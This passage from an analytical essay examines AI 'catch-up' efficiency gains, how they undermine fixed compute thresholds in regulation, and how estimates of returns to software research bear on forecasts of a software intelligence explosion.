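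These lags don't directly measure the catch-up rate either. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that DeepSeek-V3.2, released less than five months later, took 4.2 × 10²⁴. The two models score 147 and 146 on Epoch's index. By these figures, a compute gap of more than a hundredfold closed in less than five months, which is much faster than even 57× a year. But the Grok estimate is speculative, and xAI probably used much more compute than it needed. DeepSeek may also have had a more efficient recipe from the start, in which case its improvements to that recipe didn't have to close a hundredfold gap.

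### Fixed compute thresholds

Some rules for AI developers apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Compute is a convenient trigger because regulators can measure it before a model exists, but catch-up progress steadily reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability.

A rule with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, meant to cover models as capable as GPT-4, would miss Kimi K2.5, a much stronger open Chinese model from January 2026. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 was trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scores 126, while Kimi K2.5 was trained with only 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 148.

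Regulators could lower the threshold every year so that it keeps covering the same capability. The next table shows how low a threshold that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP would have to go.

| Catch-up rate | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 16× | 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.9 × 10²² FLOP |
| 57× | 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP |

If the threshold fell 16× a year, it would be about an eighth of GPT-3's training compute after two years. It would cover many models much weaker than GPT-4, because most developers are less efficient than the record holder. A regulator who assumed 3× a year would by then set the threshold almost 30 times too high and miss the efficient models the rule was meant to catch.

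By contrast, a rule aimed at the most capable models of the day needs a compute threshold that rises as leading companies use more compute. If they increase their compute 5× a year, the threshold would be 25 times higher after two years, whereas the threshold for a fixed capability would be 256 times lower at a catch-up rate of 16× a year. A single threshold therefore can't serve both purposes for long. Even the rising threshold could miss some frontier models, since Anthropic's chief architect has said that some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

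Pilz and colleagues still see value in overseeing the largest users of compute, because most new dangerous capabilities will probably appear in their models first. They suggest requiring those companies to test for such capabilities and share what they find, so that governments can prepare before the capabilities spread. The catch-up rate determines how long governments have to prepare. But a compute threshold offers little protection against specialized models, because some need little compute to train. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP.

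### Automated research with no new chips

The other forecast concerns what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers. Better AI would do better research, which would produce better AI. If this feedback kept accelerating progress without any growth in compute, the result would be what researchers call a software intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that one is plausible.

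Catch-up progress is the wrong measure here because the leading AI has to become more capable than any existing model. A millionfold rise in effective compute at the frontier would be far more useful to the company than a millionfold fall in the compute needed to match GPT-4, which would give it a very cheap GPT-4. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, cite an estimate that the rise at the frontier might amount to 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable.

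Shrinking a model without losing ability would also have some value, because once a model can do a researcher's job, a company can run more copies of a smaller version on the same chips. But there are limits to what more copies can achieve. Ho and Whitfill remark in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little impact on the world.

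### The returns to software research

Whether the feedback speeds up or dies out depends on the returns to software research, r. Doubling the total research effort so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r = 1 and quadruples if r = 2.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and the amount they do grows in proportion to software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the one before if r is above 1. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the research workforce.

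Davidson and Houlden express this as

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

where p is smaller when researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. Take p = 0.5 as an illustration. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 9% longer than the last, and after ten doublings progress is 2.4 times slower. If r is 1.6, each takes 12% less time, and after ten doublings progress is almost four times faster. An error of a factor of two in r can therefore turn a slowdown into an explosion.

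To estimate r, researchers divide the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research inputs, with both measured as logarithms. Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's spending on compute, which grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year (3.7×), and its staff, which grew at 0.85 (2.3×). They gave compute a weight of 0.67, based on a guess at its share of research spending:

r = ln(yearly software factor) / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = ln(yearly software factor) / 1.15

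At 3× a year, r is 1.1 / 1.15, or about 0.95. This assumes that experimental compute can grow along with the number of researchers. If compute stays fixed and only research labour grows, the effective returns fall to a third, because labour has a weight of 0.33. The table applies both versions of the formula to the rates in use.

| Yearly software factor | r, with all inputs growing | Effective r, with compute fixed |
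|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 6× | 1.6 | 0.51 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 0.66 |
| 16× | 2.4 | 0.79 |
| 57× | 3.5 | 1.2 |

Because r is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly factor, replacing 3× with 10× multiplies r by ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. Tripling r would take a rate of 27× a year. With compute fixed, the returns pass 1 only above about 33× a year, so among the rates in the table only the 57× catch-up figure implies an explosion. Using that figure would change the conclusion for a reason that has little to do with progress at the frontier.

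These numbers are rough. Counting only one company's staff and chips leaves out academic research, whose inputs probably grew more slowly, so the true returns may be higher. The formula also comes from studies of whole economies, where inputs grow by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill doubt that it still holds when inputs grow by orders of magnitude. For example, the formula sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, although researchers have to wait for experiments to finish.

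Davidson and Houlden are more optimistic about the returns. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after adjusting for limited compute and for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. They give a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

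Such a forecast uses the yearly rate a second time, as the pace that automation speeds up. Davidson and Houlden assume that effective compute has grown about 10× a year, with software contributing half an order of magnitude, or 3.2×. With their median initial speed-up of eightfold, software would improve by four orders of magnitude in the first year if the pace then held steady. Starting from 57× a year, the same speed-up would produce 14 orders of magnitude, close to the upper end of the 6 to 16 by which they think software could improve before reaching fundamental limits.

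### Is 3× too low?

Ho argues in his Epoch AI essay that earlier studies underestimated r because they assumed software progress of 3× a year, which leaves out post-training. He writes that using his best guess of 10× instead should raise estimates of r several-fold, but by the formula above it only about doubles them. His 80% interval of 2× to 50× a year corresponds to an r between 0.6 and 3.4, so even after the correction r could still be well below or well above 1.

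The case that 3× is too low for finished models is strong, but it is less clear that 10× should replace it in this formula. Ho defines software progress as the fall in compute needed to reach the same capability, which is catch-up progress, and the estimates he surveys include Scher's 16×. A company at the frontier could not make some of that progress because it has no stronger model to learn from. If learning from stronger models accounted for a factor of 2.5 in the 10×, the remaining 4× would give an r of 1.2 instead of 2.0. The 6× estimated directly from the most capable models gives an r of 1.6, before any reduction for fixed compute.

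The figures for software progress and input growth also have to cover the same period. Dividing a recent 10× by input growth over a longer period would overstate r if software progress sped up only when reasoning models arrived. Ho says he is unsure how fast progress was before then.

Some methods also become more valuable as training runs grow, so past progress reflects growth in compute as well as research. Progress would slow if compute stopped growing. In Forethought's LSTM comparison, holding compute fixed lowered the yearly gain from 3.5× to 1.9×, which would cut r from 1.1 to 0.56. This reduction is in addition to the one in the table, which accounts for a fixed supply of compute for experiments but not for final training runs that stop growing.

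The halving is only an illustration, because a leading company would hold its compute at a far higher level than the 10¹⁸ FLOP in that comparison. Its automated researchers could look for methods that work especially well at that scale, or for many small improvements that work at any scale. Ho thinks both would probably be hard to find, since human researchers would otherwise have found more of them already, but he doesn't rule out that a very large number of capable AI researchers could succeed. He considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before examining the evidence, and puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year at about 15%.

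Better data could get around the limit on compute if AI systems could build good reinforcement learning environments by themselves. But Ho and Whitfill say that finding data to be the main source of past progress could also make an explosion look less likely. Whether data makes an explosion more or less likely may depend on whether AI systems can produce it themselves or have to collect it from people and the outside world.

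Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to settle some of these questions, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also want to test whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones. A convincing test would need frontier-scale runs, which only a few companies can afford.
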